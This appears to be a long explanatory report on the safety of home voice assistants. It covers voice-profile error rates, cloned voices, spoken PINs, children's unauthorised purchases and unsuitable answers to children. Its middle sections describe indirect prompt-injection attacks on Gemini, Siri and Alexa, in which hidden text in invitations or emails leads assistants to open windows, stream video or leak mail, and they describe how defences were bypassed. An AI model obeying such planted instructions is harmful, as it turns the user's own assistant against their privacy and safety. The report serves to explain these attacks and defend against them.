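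In April 2016 a federal court found that Amazon had failed to get parents' consent for purchases made by children, but refused to ban similar conduct in future (Benton Institute, *FTC, Amazon to Withdraw Appeals, Paving Way for Consumer Refunds*). Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents’ Permission* (2016) cites an estimate of $86 million in unauthorised charges. In November 2016 the judge rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum as too high and told Amazon to refund parents individually. He also refused to let Amazon pay in gift cards, because Amazon would recapture some of the profit. Both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017, and the next month the FTC (2017) announced that more than $70 million in charges might be eligible for refunds. Apple and Google had settled similar cases in 2014 for at least $32.5 million and $19 million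 respectively.

Amazon knew from the parent's account whose money it was taking, but the court did not accept this as the parent's agreement to each charge. Similarly, a payment card linked to a smart speaker identifies who will be charged but doesn't show that they agreed to a particular order. The ruling concerned particular apps and does not settle how a court would treat a voice order, especially one that followed a spoken "yes". But a company that relied only on the household's login as proof of consent would be repeating an argument that the court rejected in Amazon's case.

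### How a voice profile works

The usual remedy is a voice profile, a stored model of one person's voice. Amazon calls this voice ID, and Google calls it Voice Match. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Amazon's Alexa team, describes the standard method.

A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person, whatever the words, and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. To enrol, a family member says a few sentences, and the system averages the embeddings of those sentences into a profile. When somebody later makes a request, the system computes the request's embedding and scores its similarity to each profile in the household. If the best score exceeds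 a threshold, the system treats the speaker as the person with that profile, and otherwise as a guest.

*Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022) mentions that households can skip enrolment if the device collects everyday requests and sorts them by voice. This saves some effort, but a sorting mistake may put one person's speech into another's profile.

A false accept occurs when the system takes a guest for a member of the household, and a false reject when it takes a member for a guest. The threshold determines the balance between them. Suppose that a parent's own requests score 0.7 on average against the parent's profile, that guests' requests score 0.3, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

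| Threshold | Guests' requests accepted | Parent's requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 keeps out nearly all guests. But a parent who makes ten personal requests a day would be rejected more than once a day, up from about once every four days, and might well turn the feature off. Only a model that moves the two curves further apart or makes them narrower can reduce both errors at once.

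Researchers often report the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Tan and colleagues built simulated households from recordings of unrelated speakers and cut the test recordings to two seconds, about the length of a typical request. They also counted mistaking one household member for another as an error. With two randomly chosen people in the household, the basic method had an equal error rate of 2.7%. With seven people whose voices resembled each other, it was 7.9%. The second test is closer to family life, because relatives tend to share an accent and speak in the same rooms, with the same echoes. A small extra model that learned the differences within each household lowered the 7.9% to 2.9%.

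Recognising speakers gets harder on other systems too as more people enrol. *HyVox* (Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested a very low-power design for small devices and measured an equal error rate of 5.5% with two enrolled members and 13.2% with twenty. Few homes enrol twenty people, and Voice Match recognises at most six, according to GearBrain.

An error rate per request also understates what a persistent child can do. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of passing, a child who tried thirty times would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, the chance depends on the speaker's voice, and relatives who live in the home are the most likely to pass by accident. A daughter who sounds like her mother may get through on most days, while an uncle with a deep voice could try all evening and fail.

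A voice assistant can use different voice-matching thresholds for different tasks. Tan and colleagues note that engineers choose the threshold to suit the application. A loose threshold is fine for picking a playlist, where a mistake means hearing a sibling's music, but a strict one makes more sense for reading out email.

A profile also protects only the features that the settings link to it. Google says that its older Assistant treats an unmatched voice as a guest and withholds personal results, such as calendar entries. But Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* warns that if an owner turns Voice Match off and personal results back on, anyone can get them. On Alexa, an owner can restrict voice purchases to "Only recognized voices", but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, that setting does not cover digital purchases such as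 Kindle books and Prime videos. This gap is odd given the in-app case, because a child may be more tempted by a film that plays immediately than by a parcel that arrives the next day.

According to Pocket-lint, Alexa introduced children's profiles in June 2021 and uses them to filter out unsuitable content. If Alexa mistakes a child for a parent, the child can bypass this filter as well as make purchases.

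### Cloned voices

Software can now imitate a particular person from a short sample of speech. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such clones could pass speaker recognition. Clones often passed even when the system was set to wrongly accept only about 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors. Raising the threshold offers limited protection, because a good clone scores nearly as well as the real person. However, they tested a research model on Mandarin speech, not a household assistant.

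The evidence on actual assistants is older and mixed. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024) found that about half of its synthetic commands could activate an assistant. Activation is a weak test, though, because Alexa wakes for anybody. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) notes this and adds that Alexa checked the speaker only for certain private operations, such as email and purchases. In that survey's tests, voices made with the quickest kind of cloning never activated Siri or Samsung's Bixby. Cloning has improved since 2023, and the assistants' defences may have improved too, so both results are weak evidence about the products on sale in December 2026.

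For most families, voice cloning is probably a smaller risk than an assistant mistaking one person's natural voice for another's. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) reports that in limited tests, a different person's natural voice sometimes reached data that Alexa's voice profiles were supposed to protect. A teenager at home can try this just by speaking to the device. A clone is more useful to someone who has recordings of the victim and a way to play sound in the victim's home, and a former partner may well have both.

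### Codes that everyone can hear

Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional four-digit code that the customer says to confirm an order, so a voice alone is not enough to buy something. With the code turned on, neither Brooke Neitzel nor Jim Patton could have bought a dollhouse by accident.

Amazon is stricter about unlocking doors. When it first let Alexa do this, Consumer Reports found that the feature was off by default. To enable it, the owner had to re-enter the account's email address and password and choose a PIN, then say the PIN each time they unlocked the door. Three wrong attempts disabled the feature. According to instructions the lock maker Solity (2026) published in January, unlocking by voice still requires a four-digit PIN. Eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa* shows that Google's assistant also uses a spoken code.

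There are 10,000 four-digit codes, so a stranger guessing at random has 3 chances in 10,000 of opening the door before the feature shuts down. Marcus's neighbour would have stayed outside. But anyone who has heard the code needs only one attempt. A customer at a cash machine can cover the keypad, but when someone says a PIN to a speaker across the kitchen, the whole family, any guests and possibly someone at an open window can hear it. After a month of this, the code still works well against people who have never been in the house, but it does little to stop a child who lives there.

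Lock maker Schlage advises owners to change the PIN regularly, and whenever someone learns it. This is the main advantage of a code over a voice profile, because nobody can change their voice after a babysitter leaves or someone clones it. Requiring both would make a stolen code less useful, since the thief would also need the right voice. But according to iDownloadBlog, at least one version of Alexa's purchase settings let customers who had given the purchase code once skip it from then on if Alexa recognised their voice, and this option was on by default. Parents didn't have to repeat the code in front of their children, but a false voice match could lead straight to a purchase.

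### The right command and the wrong listener

In *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*, Tom's Guide writer Amanda Caswell describes using Alexa+ at home when her ten-year-old son said "Show recent orders". Without asking for a password or code, the device displayed her Amazon orders and began reading them aloud. The orders included all the presents she had hidden for his upcoming birthday.

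Alexa+ interpreted the boy's request correctly, and the household's settings let anyone ask about orders. The harm came from who heard the answer. Requiring confirmation before purchases would not have helped, because nothing was bought or sent. Caswell complains that Alexa doesn't distinguish between the people asking, but she also recommends setting up voice profiles to limit what children can access, and a profile might have kept the surprise from being spoiled.

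It would not have done so if she had asked for the list herself with her son at the table. Her voice would have matched and she would have had permission, but he would still have learned about the shirt. A voice profile identifies the person talking, not who else is in the room.

Users can keep information from people nearby by controlling where the assistant announces or displays it. Caswell advises turning off the setting that lets Alexa name products in its shopping notifications. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* says customers with a voice profile can have personal reminders delivered only to their phone. Google lets owners stop calendar events from appearing unprompted on a shared display, where anyone nearby could read them.

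These settings work only for kinds of information that someone anticipated. An assistant with open-ended tool use can combine an order, an email and a calendar entry in one reply to "What's happening this weekend?", and any of them might be a secret from someone in the kitchen. It could send possibly sensitive answers to the owner's phone, but it would have to guess which ones those are. A list of recent orders, for example, is usually harmless but could reveal a present just before a birthday.

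## Instructions hidden in emails, invitations and web pages

Voice profiles and spoken codes check the person who is talking, so they don't help when an instruction comes from someone who never talks to the assistant. Suppose a woman asks her phone what she has on this week. The voice is hers and she is allowed to see her own calendar, but one entry is an invitation from a stranger, with an instruction for the assistant in its title. Soon afterwards, the windows in her flat open. Three researchers got this result from Google's assistant in early 2025, using their own accounts.

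In indirect prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if the user had given them. Untrusted content is text or sound from anyone other than the user, such as an email, an invitation or a web page. The victim is the user, who may only have asked an everyday question. In direct prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker types the instructions into the assistant.

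### One stream of text

When Siri AI found the message about coconut cookies, the model received a friend's words in the same stream of text as the presenter's request. The message was only a remark about food, but if it had contained an instruction, the model would have had to work out from the text alone that it did not come from the presenter.

Older software has less trouble with this because it keeps commands and data separate. An email program displays the sentence "delete all my photos" without acting on it. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website treats text typed by a visitor as part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never reads it as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation.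 Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, and that the model cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. Developers can't simply turn off the model's ability to follow plain-language instructions, because that ability also makes it useful.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a June 2026 talk for developers, recommends "spotlighting", which means putting tags around untrusted text to tell the model not to trust it. The tags influence the model but can't force it to obey, because they are part of the same text input. Apple therefore calls spotlighting a probabilistic defence and warns that an attacker may word the hidden text to cancel the tags' effect.

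### A changed detail or a changed action

Apple's talk distinguishes two effects of a successful injection, which it calls data poisoning and action poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a detail of the action the user requested. For example, the user wants to text their mother, but the message goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, but the assistant sends the email's contents to a website the attacker controls.

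A changed detail is probably harder to notice than a changed action. The user expected a message to go out and hears that one did, as when an assistant picks the wrong Chris by mistake. A changed action may surprise the user if they can see or hear its effect. They may notice a window opening but not a web request in the background.

Apple also warns about tools that look harmless, such as a kitchen timer. If the timer has a text label, an injection can store further instructions there. When the user later asks which timers are running, the label goes back into the model's input and may affect a new conversation. Developers therefore have to treat some text that the assistant itself saved as untrusted.

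### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an assistant is open to data theft when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content that could contain an attacker's instructions, and can communicate outward, which lets the stolen data reach the attacker. The theft also requires the model to obey those instructions, and nobody has yet built a useful model that never does.

The new assistants easily meet the condition about private data. Siri AI needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years, according to Sullivan (2026) in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*. Untrusted content can reach the assistants almost as easily, since anyone who knows an email address can send text to it. Siri AI can search a whole mailbox, whereas Alexa+ customers choose which emails to forward, though Alexa+ also uses websites that strangers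 write. Willison considers the routes for outward communication almost limitless, because even a link that the user clicks can send information out. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (March 2025), Willison called the planned Siri the worst possible combination for such attacks and guessed that this was behind the delay.

If the argument is right, removing any one condition should stop the theft, and each removal has a price.

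An assistant cannot leak private data that it cannot read. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS* (Klosowski, 2026) explains how owners can restrict what Siri AI reads. These restrictions also make the assistant less useful, since Siri could not have found the coconut cookies without access to messages.

Companies have usually preferred to block the routes by which data could reach an attacker, and Willison notes that they fixed most of the reported cases this way. The assistant can then go on reading everything it read before, but it is hard to find every route. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (January 2026) described an attack by the security company Miggo that copied details of private meetings into a new calendar entry. In some companies' set-ups the attacker could see that entry, though few people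 would think of it as a way to send data out. Google confirmed the problem and mitigated it.

Keeping out untrusted content stops the attack at its source, but it also prevents the assistant from summarising an inbox or reading out a text from a friend. Filtering by sender preserves more of these functions. Google Calendar, for example, can limit automatic entries to invitations from known senders, but this doesn't stop an attacker the user knows, such as a former partner.

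Removing any one condition does stop data theft, as Willison says, if the removal is complete, but other harms require fewer conditions. Apple broadens outward communication to include any action with a side effect, such as ordering tea or deleting a photo. Some of these actions, such as opening a window, can cause harm without the attacker needing any private data. An attacker can also cause harm without using tools, by having the assistant tell the user something false. The Hacker News (2026) gives the example of a driver who hears a fake message from their manager asking them to upload documents, and then uploads them.

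| What the assistant lacks | Theft of emails | Opening a window | A false message read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| Outward communication | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| All actions with side effects | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
| Untrusted content | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

Only the last row covers everything, but it would rule out much of what Apple, Amazon and Google advertise. As a compromise, the assistant could temporarily lose its riskier tools, or have to ask before using them, once it has read a stranger's text. That works well for "What's on this week?", which needs no tools afterwards. It works less well for planning a party, where the assistant has to read friends' messages and then write to the same friends.

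### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the fullest public study of a consumer assistant. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, attacked Gemini on the web and on phones, as well as the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The attacker in their study knows the victim's email address and has an ordinary laptop, but has no special knowledge of Gemini's internals. The attacker sends an invitation or email, or shares a document, and waits for the victim to ask the assistant about meetings, emails or files.

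Google had already tried to contain such attacks. In Gemini, a central model planned the work and passed tasks to agents, such as a calendar agent and a home agent, each with its own tools. Agents could not start one another, and each one's working text stayed private. But the central model had to receive the agents' results, and the calendar agent's results included event titles. The stranger's words therefore reached the central model, which was the only part of the system that could start the home agent.

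The study sorts 14 scenarios into five classes. The ratings before and after mitigation are the researchers' own:

| Class | Scenarios and ratings |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: hidden text distorts the current conversation | Offensive speech (high, then low); spam (medium, then very low); phishing (very high, then medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning: false information enters the assistant's saved memory | Disinformation (low, then very low) |
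| Tool misuse: the agent that read the hidden text misuses its own tools | Adding or deleting calendar events (medium, then very low) |
| Automatic agent invocation: a different agent acts | Opening windows (critical, then medium); switching on a boiler (high, then low); switching lights (high, then low) |
| Automatic app invocation: the assistant opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium, then very low); locating the user (high, then low); streaming video of the user (critical, then medium); leaking meetings (very high, then medium); leaking emails (critical, then medium); a worm (critical, then medium) |

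Nassi and colleagues opened connected windows and turned on a boiler and lights in a home. They also got a phone to join a Zoom call and stream video of its user. Two of the 14 scenarios have weaker support. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by another researcher. The other scenario is a worm that would steal a victim's emails and then send itself to the victim's contacts, which they say attackers could build from the email theft.

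The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the text lists ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. The 73% probably comes from counting the video attack twice, giving 11 out of 15, because the results have separate rows for the versions sent by invitation and by email.

### Scoring an opened window

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars. They assign each threat an impact level and a likelihood level, then use a matrix to combine the two into a risk rating.

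Impact has four parts (financial, operational, safety and privacy), each rated on a five-step scale from negligible to critical. The highest of the four ratings is the overall impact. Opening a window costs nothing, so the financial impact is negligible. The operational impact is minor because the owner can easily close it. The safety impact is severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact is critical because someone could photograph the people inside. The overall impact is therefore critical.

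Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The researchers scored the window twice, once for the assistant as they found it and once assuming Google had adopted a set of defences they propose.

| Factor | As they found it | With their proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
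| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (someone with a PhD in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant works inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (an everyday request) | 2 (an everyday request) |

The first average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

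Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely", and a critical impact that is very likely makes a critical risk. With the defences, the average is

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This is "unlikely", a band that runs from 0.6 to just under 1.2, and the matrix then gives a medium risk.

The second result only just falls in its band. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and raise the risk to high. "Very likely" also measures how easy the attack is, not how many people would want to carry it out or how many homes have motorised windows connected to Google Home. Most homes surely have none. A reader can reasonably accept that the attack was easy and still think it threatened few households in 2025.

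The lower ratings are also predictions, because the researchers did not attack a version of Gemini with their defences in place. One of these defences would run a request twice, with and without the outside text, and ask the user for approval if the planned actions differed. A question about the week's events should not involve a window, so the check ought to catch the attack. But it would also interrupt the user unnecessarily when a friend's message legitimately changes the plan for a party.

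### Google's layers of defence

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement for the paper dated 26 June, Google thanked them and said that it had sped up its work on defences. It also said that it had rerun the original attacks, along with many variations, and that its new measures withstood them. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them.

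Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the system. The first defence is in the model itself, which Google trains on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Around the model are five more layers:

1. Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, scan emails and files for malicious instructions and remove what they find before Gemini answers.
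2. Extra instructions around the content remind the model to do the user's task and ignore any others. Google calls this "security thought reinforcement". It resembles Apple's spotlighting and has the same weakness.
3. Filters refuse to load images from outside addresses and strip suspicious links from answers, which closes some of the ways out.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
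5. After blocking an attack, Gemini notifies the user and links to an explanation.

According to Nassi and colleagues, these measures were either missing or ineffective when they ran their tests.

The main reason for having several layers is that they fail in different ways. A classifier may miss an unusual wording, but the attacker still needs an unblocked link or the user's approval. Confirmations and link filters mostly follow fixed rules in ordinary code. Apple advises developers to start with such rules because people can check exactly what they guarantee. Rules are also quicker to repair than classifiers. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google can change a rule with a configuration update, while a classifier needs new training data. Google produces this data by collecting attacks from its own testers, outside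 researchers and public reports, then generating variations on them.

### How the defences have held

Google has fixed each reported attack, but researchers have kept finding new ones. Or Yair, who co-wrote the study, later used messages that arrived as phone notifications to reproduce almost all the earlier effects on Gemini's voice assistant, including control of windows. He reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Google confirmed a fix on 14 November. Yair also planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which he had not managed before. This memory belongs to the user's account, so an attack on a phone could affect a speaker at home.

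Yair's success suggests that the medium risk rating for the window was too low, although Google's defences differed from those the study had proposed. The study assumed that an attacker would need to know how the defences worked internally, but Yair tested Gemini from the outside. Changing only the knowledge score from 0 back to 2 raises the average to 1.5 and the risk to high.

SafeBreach argues that voice makes these attacks easier. A spoken assistant keeps a conversation going by asking questions, and people who are driving or cooking answer without looking at the screen. They also tend to trust a message that seems to come from someone they know.

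AppleInsider reports that researchers at RSAC manipulated Apple's on-device model in 76 of 100 tests, and that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

These attacks are hard to stop partly because attackers can adapt to defences. SecurityWeek reports an evaluation of Gemini 2.0 in which attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) responded with an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, because finding them by hand is slow. This should help against variations on known attacks, but Yair and Miggo both found weaknesses that Google had evidently missed in its own testing or not yet fixed.

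Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. If such a filter had an independent 95% chance of catching each of 20 malicious messages, at least one would get through about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, and can send a message that works to more people with almost no extra effort. A filter that stops most attempts still helps, especially against careless attackers, but it doesn't justify giving the assistant more power.

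Google no longer presents hidden instructions as a problem with a final fix. Gavish writes that it is not one "you 'solve' and move on". He says that training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often they still work. Others take a similar view of the field as a whole. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. A month later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days, all through the same flaw. One of their targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for web browsers.

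### Attacks on real households

All the attacks on assistants described so far were demonstrations by researchers. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports no evidence that anyone used Yair's later method against real victims, and AppleInsider says the same of the weakness in Apple's model. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of a hidden instruction harming a household through Alexa+, Siri AI or Gemini for Home.

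People outside laboratories also hide text for AI systems to read. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) discusses hidden text found in a US court filing. A court filing is very different from a smart speaker, but the example shows that someone with a motive will try this even if they are not a security researcher.

The lack of reported victims suggests that criminals have not run large campaigns. If they had sent a working attack to millions of Gemini users, some users would probably have noticed and complained, and security companies would have had many copies to study. Criminals may also see little reason to try these attacks while ordinary phishing emails still work.

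It is weaker evidence about attacks on one person. Nassi and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be a spouse or boss who wants to know where someone is, a burglar, or an obsessive fan. Such an attacker needs to send only one invitation. A victim who has seen the assistant turn on the wrong light before may assume that an open window is another bug. The company's logs might contain the invitation that caused it, but someone would have to suspect an attack and check them.

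## Content and suggestions unsuitable for children

An assistant can also harm a child by what it says, even if nobody attacks it and it takes no action. A five-year-old may make a legitimate request for a song or a story and still hear something unsuitable for children.

A voice assistant can expose children to unsuitable content by fetching it from a catalogue, repeating a dangerous suggestion it found online, or generating something unsuitable itself. Each of these needs a different fix. A music service can label explicit tracks, and a company can block a known bad web page. But a newly generated sentence has no label, so another program has to check it before the speaker plays it.

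### A song request and a penny

At the end of 2016, a video spread online in which a toddler asked an Amazon Echo for a song. Alexa replied with a string of pornographic terms while adults shouted at it to stop. The most likely explanation is that Alexa misrecognized the child's speech and read out the closest match in a music catalogue. If so, Alexa was reading an existing title rather than generating text, and a filter on explicit titles would have prevented the incident.

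In December 2021, Kristin Livdahl's ten-year-old daughter asked Alexa for a challenge after she and her mother had been copying exercises from YouTube. According to WHDH, the Echo told the girl to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which could have given her a severe shock or started a fire. AppleInsider's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live electrical socket with penny* explains that this "penny challenge" had gone viral on TikTok. Alexa answered general questions with a web search, and nothing guaranteed the quality of the page it found. A page warning parents about the challenge has to describe it, so an assistant that reads out a single sentence can present the challenge as an instruction and leave out the warning.

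Mixmag's *Alexa told 10-year-old to put penny in a plug socket* reports that Amazon told the BBC it fixed the error as soon as it learned of it. If the fix was to block that answer, it would not have stopped Alexa from suggesting the next dangerous craze. Newer assistants have an advantage because a language model processes the search result before answering and may well identify touching live metal as dangerous.

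### A question about a skirt

The best-documented case of an assistant generating something unsuitable comes from early 2026. WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026) reports that a girl in Texas asked Alexa for a silly story, as she often did, and then started telling her own story about a princess. Alexa interrupted: "Hold that thought, I'd love to see what you're wearing." The girl said she had a skirt on, and Alexa asked to look at it. It then said that the experience wasn't quite ready for kids yet, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas Mom Ditches All Her Alexa Devices*. When the girl's mother, Christine Hosterman, confronted it, Alexa apologised and said it could not see anything.

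Amazon said Alexa had misunderstood a request and tried to launch Show and Tell, a feature that describes what the device's camera sees, such as a grocery item the customer is holding. The feature does not work when a child profile is in use, so the camera never turned on.

Hosterman was not satisfied, and a technology expert consulted by the reporters suspected that a person had taken over the conversation. Amazon replied that its employees cannot do this. Hosterman also said that the transcript had changed when she turned the device back on. Amazon said that employees cannot edit transcripts, but that the text on the screen may update automatically as a conversation is finalised. Amazon's account seems more likely, because an intruder would have had little reason to add that the feature wasn't ready for children.

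If Amazon is right, Alexa selected the wrong tool, as adults' assistants did in many of their mistakes. The child profile blocked the camera but not the sentence asking the girl to show her clothes. That sentence matters even with the camera off, because a four-year-old cannot tell whether the camera is on and may learn that such requests are normal. Amazon has since changed the response, so that Alexa says the feature is unavailable when a child profile is active. This fixes one feature, but others written for adults may open with lines that sound just as bad to a parent.

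*Woman Says Her Kid Was Asking Alexa Questions About Pokemon* (Ghosh, 2026) reports another mother's allegation that Alexa started getting "personal" with her child. A parent's account alone is weak evidence of what the device said or why. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no comparable public case involving Siri AI or Gemini for Home. This may be little indication of their quality, since Siri AI is new and runs mostly on personal devices, and Gemini for Home is still in early access.

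### Why filters for adults fall short

An answer that is fine for an adult can be dangerous for a child. The toy robot Miko 3 told researchers who had set the user's age to five that they could find matches "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace." A typical filter looks for content that would be harmful or offensive to almost anyone, so it can miss an answer like this, which contains no offensive words.

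Safeguards meant for older users can themselves produce content unsuitable for children. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. The reply resembles the standard messages chatbots give users in distress, which may save a teenager's life but needlessly expose a three-year-old to the subject of self-harm.

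The assistant may also fail to detect that a child is present. eSafety's *Amazon Alexa* notes that Amazon sets no minimum age for Alexa. On a shared speaker, the available signs of age are a profile created by a parent, a match with a known voice or face, and clues in the conversation, such as a request for a princess story. Each of these can fail, because a visiting child has no profile, a voice match can be wrong, and children also overhear what adults request, such as the news at breakfast.

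Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, point out that children may respond to a refusal by repeating the demand more forcefully or pleading that they are scared. They argue that a vague "I can't help with that" invites another try, while a clear warning with advice to ask an adult is more likely to stop the requests.

Long conversations increase the risk of unsuitable content. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A user can also approach a forbidden topic gradually, so that each question seems only slightly different from the last. One remedy is to limit what the assistant retains between prompts. Miko 3 retained almost nothing in 2025 tests, which left little room for a conversation to drift. However, a child can't develop a story over an evening with an assistant that doesn't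 retain the earlier parts.

### Children's modes and the "Sassy" style

The three companies offer parents different controls:

| Assistant | Parental controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | A child profile turns on Alexa+ Kids; parents can set and monitor limits on content and time | A different experience, with extra moderation |
| Gemini | Google's Family Link turns access on or off, with a minimum age of 13 and parental consent | Mainly decides whether the child can use it |
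| Apple's AI features | Screen Time can block Apple Intelligence features and the ChatGPT extension | Mainly decides whether the child can use them |

The entries for Google and Apple come from *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* by Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), who criticise such controls as too coarse because a child with access generally gets the same chatbot as everyone else. The paper came out before Siri AI, so Apple may offer more options now.

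A parental on/off control works better on a child's own phone than on a shared speaker. A parent can block Gemini on a twelve-year-old's account, but a kitchen speaker might still answer the child as a guest.

According to Amazon's description in the story WBBJ carried, Alexa+ Kids adds safeguards for children to the ones that apply to everybody. If a child brings up a sensitive topic, Alexa may suggest asking a trusted adult. The mode blocks voice purchases, which would have stopped the dollhouse order, and leaves out songs with explicit lyrics on Amazon Music and iHeartRadio. But a parent must first create and enable a child profile, so these protections are least likely to help families who never open the settings.

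Amazon has also added an optional, ruder style to Alexa+ for adults. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode* describes a sarcastic style that may use explicit language, alongside the milder Brief, Chill and Sweet styles. "Sassy" still excludes explicit sexual content, hate speech, self-harm content and targeted personal attacks. Customers turn it on in the Alexa app, which on an iPhone can require a further identity check such as Face ID. The style is unavailable when Amazon Kids is on.

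The identity check verifies only the person who turns the style on, so a child may still hear it. In a home without Amazon Kids, a parent could enable "Sassy" one evening and forget about it, and a six-year-old could hear it when asking for a joke the next morning. ConsumerAffairs sensibly advises families to check which style is active on each shared device.

### Testing models with children's questions

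Jiao and colleagues built a test of how language models respond to young users. They adapted 200 risky prompts from sources such as studies of child behaviour, online youth communities and existing safety tests. Half represent children aged 7 to 12 and cover topics such as pranks, bullying and invasions of privacy. The other half represent teenagers aged 13 to 17 and cover topics such as self-harm, drugs and treating the chatbot as a person.

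The researchers sent the prompts to eight models, and human reviewers marked each answer as safe or harmful for the intended age. Over five rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave safe answers about 95.0% of the time, GPT-4o about 94.5%, Gemini 2.0 90.2%, and the weakest model, Mistral-7B, 71.5%. On 200 prompts, that is about 10 harmful answers for Claude, 11 for GPT-4o, 20 for Gemini and 57 for Mistral.

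Reviewers also graded answers from 0, a firm refusal with helpful advice, to 5, active encouragement. These grades involve judgement. For example, one sample answer to someone who wants to vomit to lose weight warns that this can be harmful and recommends a health professional. The paper uses this answer to illustrate "partial compliance", but many parents would probably call it a good answer.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, and most of what children ask is harmless, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The models are well behind those available in December 2026, and the test used them without the extra filters of a product like Alexa+ Kids. The test also seems to have relied on single questions, so it cannot measure what happens when a child persists. The prompt categories the paper describes for younger children add up to 92, although it gives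 the total as 100.

A more serious limitation is that every test prompt is risky, so a model that firmly refused every question would get a perfect score even though it would be useless for homework.

### What talking toys reveal about assistants

More evidence on long conversations comes from AI toys, which are typically stuffed animals or small robots containing a chatbot. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) describes tests by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Researchers bought four toys but fully tested only three, because one could not keep its internet connection. They asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

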